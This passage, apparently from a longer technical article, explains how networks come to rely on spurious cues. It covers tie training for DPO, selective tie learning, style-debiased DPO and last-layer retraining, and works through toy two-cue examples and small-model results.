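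Whether a compromise is safe also depends on the task. If two goals are compatible, an agent can satisfy both, as the maze network did when the cheese lay on the way to the corner. If they are incompatible, averaging can produce an action that serves neither, such as steering straight ahead when one cue calls for a sharp left turn and the other for a sharp right. The maze network's turn away from cheese three tiles off is also hard to call safer than a firm choice of either goal.

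### Breaking the correlation in the data

The 2% of levels with moved coins worked because the agent could learn from them which cue earned the reward. Tie training does something similar for language models that learn from preferences, given as pairs of responses with the better one labelled. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) addresses models that learn to favour features such as length or flattery because these correlate with quality in the training data.

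Moya and colleagues analyze direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model directly on the pairs. For a simple linear policy, DPO amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. Using an approximation that holds when those differences produce small outputs, they prove that the best fit generally gives weight to a spurious feature if preferred responses have more of it on average, or if it is correlated with the features that determine quality. More data of the same kind doesn't remove this weight.

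A tie is a pair of responses that are equally good but differ in a spurious feature. Tie training adds such pairs to the data and labels the winner at random. In the two-cue example, with colour as the intended cue, a tie is an example in which only shape is present and the label is a coin flip. Under the squared loss it contributes c2² plus a constant, so a share t of ties gives

average loss = (1 − t)·(1 − c1 − c2)² + t·c2² + a constant.

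For any positive t, the minimum is at c1 = 1 and c2 = 0. Dropout penalises both contributions, but ties penalise only the unwanted one, so with ties the network commits to the intended cue instead of hedging. With t = 0.1 and equally large cues, however, gradient descent removes shape's contribution about 38 times more slowly than it fits the ordinary examples.

The blog post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* describes a test on a small language model that recommended one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Irrelevant details such as street number and lobby size had a correlation of 0.99 with quality in training. The tests kept, removed or reversed that correlation, and the table gives the percentage of correct choices.

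| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 92 | 74 | 64 |
| With 30% ties that differed little in the irrelevant details | 91 | 82 | 77 |
| With 30% ties that differed a lot | 92 | 83 | 87 |

The model trained on preferences alone was hedging, since it chose correctly more than half the time when the irrelevant details pointed the wrong way. Adding ties moved it towards the intended features with almost no loss in performance on ordinary examples. However, this result comes from one small model trained on artificial data, and the irrelevant features were known in advance.

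A tie gives the model no training signal if the model already scores the two responses equally. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows that the signal grows with the gap between the two scores. It has about a quarter of its maximum strength at a gap of 0.5 and about 98% at a gap of 4.5. Training on ties with large gaps reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as training on randomly chosen ties, but with fewer ties.

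For pairs that differ only in style, *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) always labels the response in the less favoured style as the winner, with a weight chosen to cancel the favoured style's average advantage at the start of training. The paper does not compare these reversed labels with random ones. One theoretical advantage of random labels is that they stop pushing once the feature's unwanted contribution reaches zero, while reversed labels could push it below zero and make the model averse to the feature.

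Tie training needs someone to judge that two responses are equally good. If that judge relies on a cue that is only correlated with quality, pairs that tie on the cue can't remove the model's reliance on it. A commenter on the tie-training post raised this problem, and the reply conceded that ties judged by a careful but imperfect assessment can't make the model track quality better than that assessment does. Such ties can still reduce the model's reliance on cruder signals, including ones nobody has identified, as long as the tied pairs differ in them.

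### Retraining the last layer

If a network already represents both cues, changing how the last layer combines them may be enough. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) retrained only the last layer of a trained network, using a small dataset in which the cues were no longer correlated. On standard image benchmarks, this performed as well as methods that intervened throughout training. The result is consistent with later work by Springer and colleagues, who used probes to recover the harder cue from the features of ordinary networks.

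The method depends on hidden units combining the cues differently. If some units respond to colour and others to shape, retraining the last layer on balanced data can remove colour's contribution completely. In the linear two-cue example, however, training from near-zero weights gives every hidden unit the same mixture. When colour is twice as large as shape, each unit's activation is four parts colour to one part shape, and the last layer can rescale that mixture but can't change its proportions.

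Suppose shape is the intended cue and half the new examples are conflicts. Retraining the last layer to minimize the squared loss makes it output 0.29 when the cues agree and −0.18 when they conflict, where the target is 1 in both cases. The retrained network is still wrong in every conflict, even though shape contributed a fifth of its original output.

Real networks start from larger random weights and have nonlinear units, so their features are more varied than this. But if the hidden layers learn only the easy cue, the last layer has nothing else to use. Noise could therefore help by keeping the harder cue in the hidden layers.
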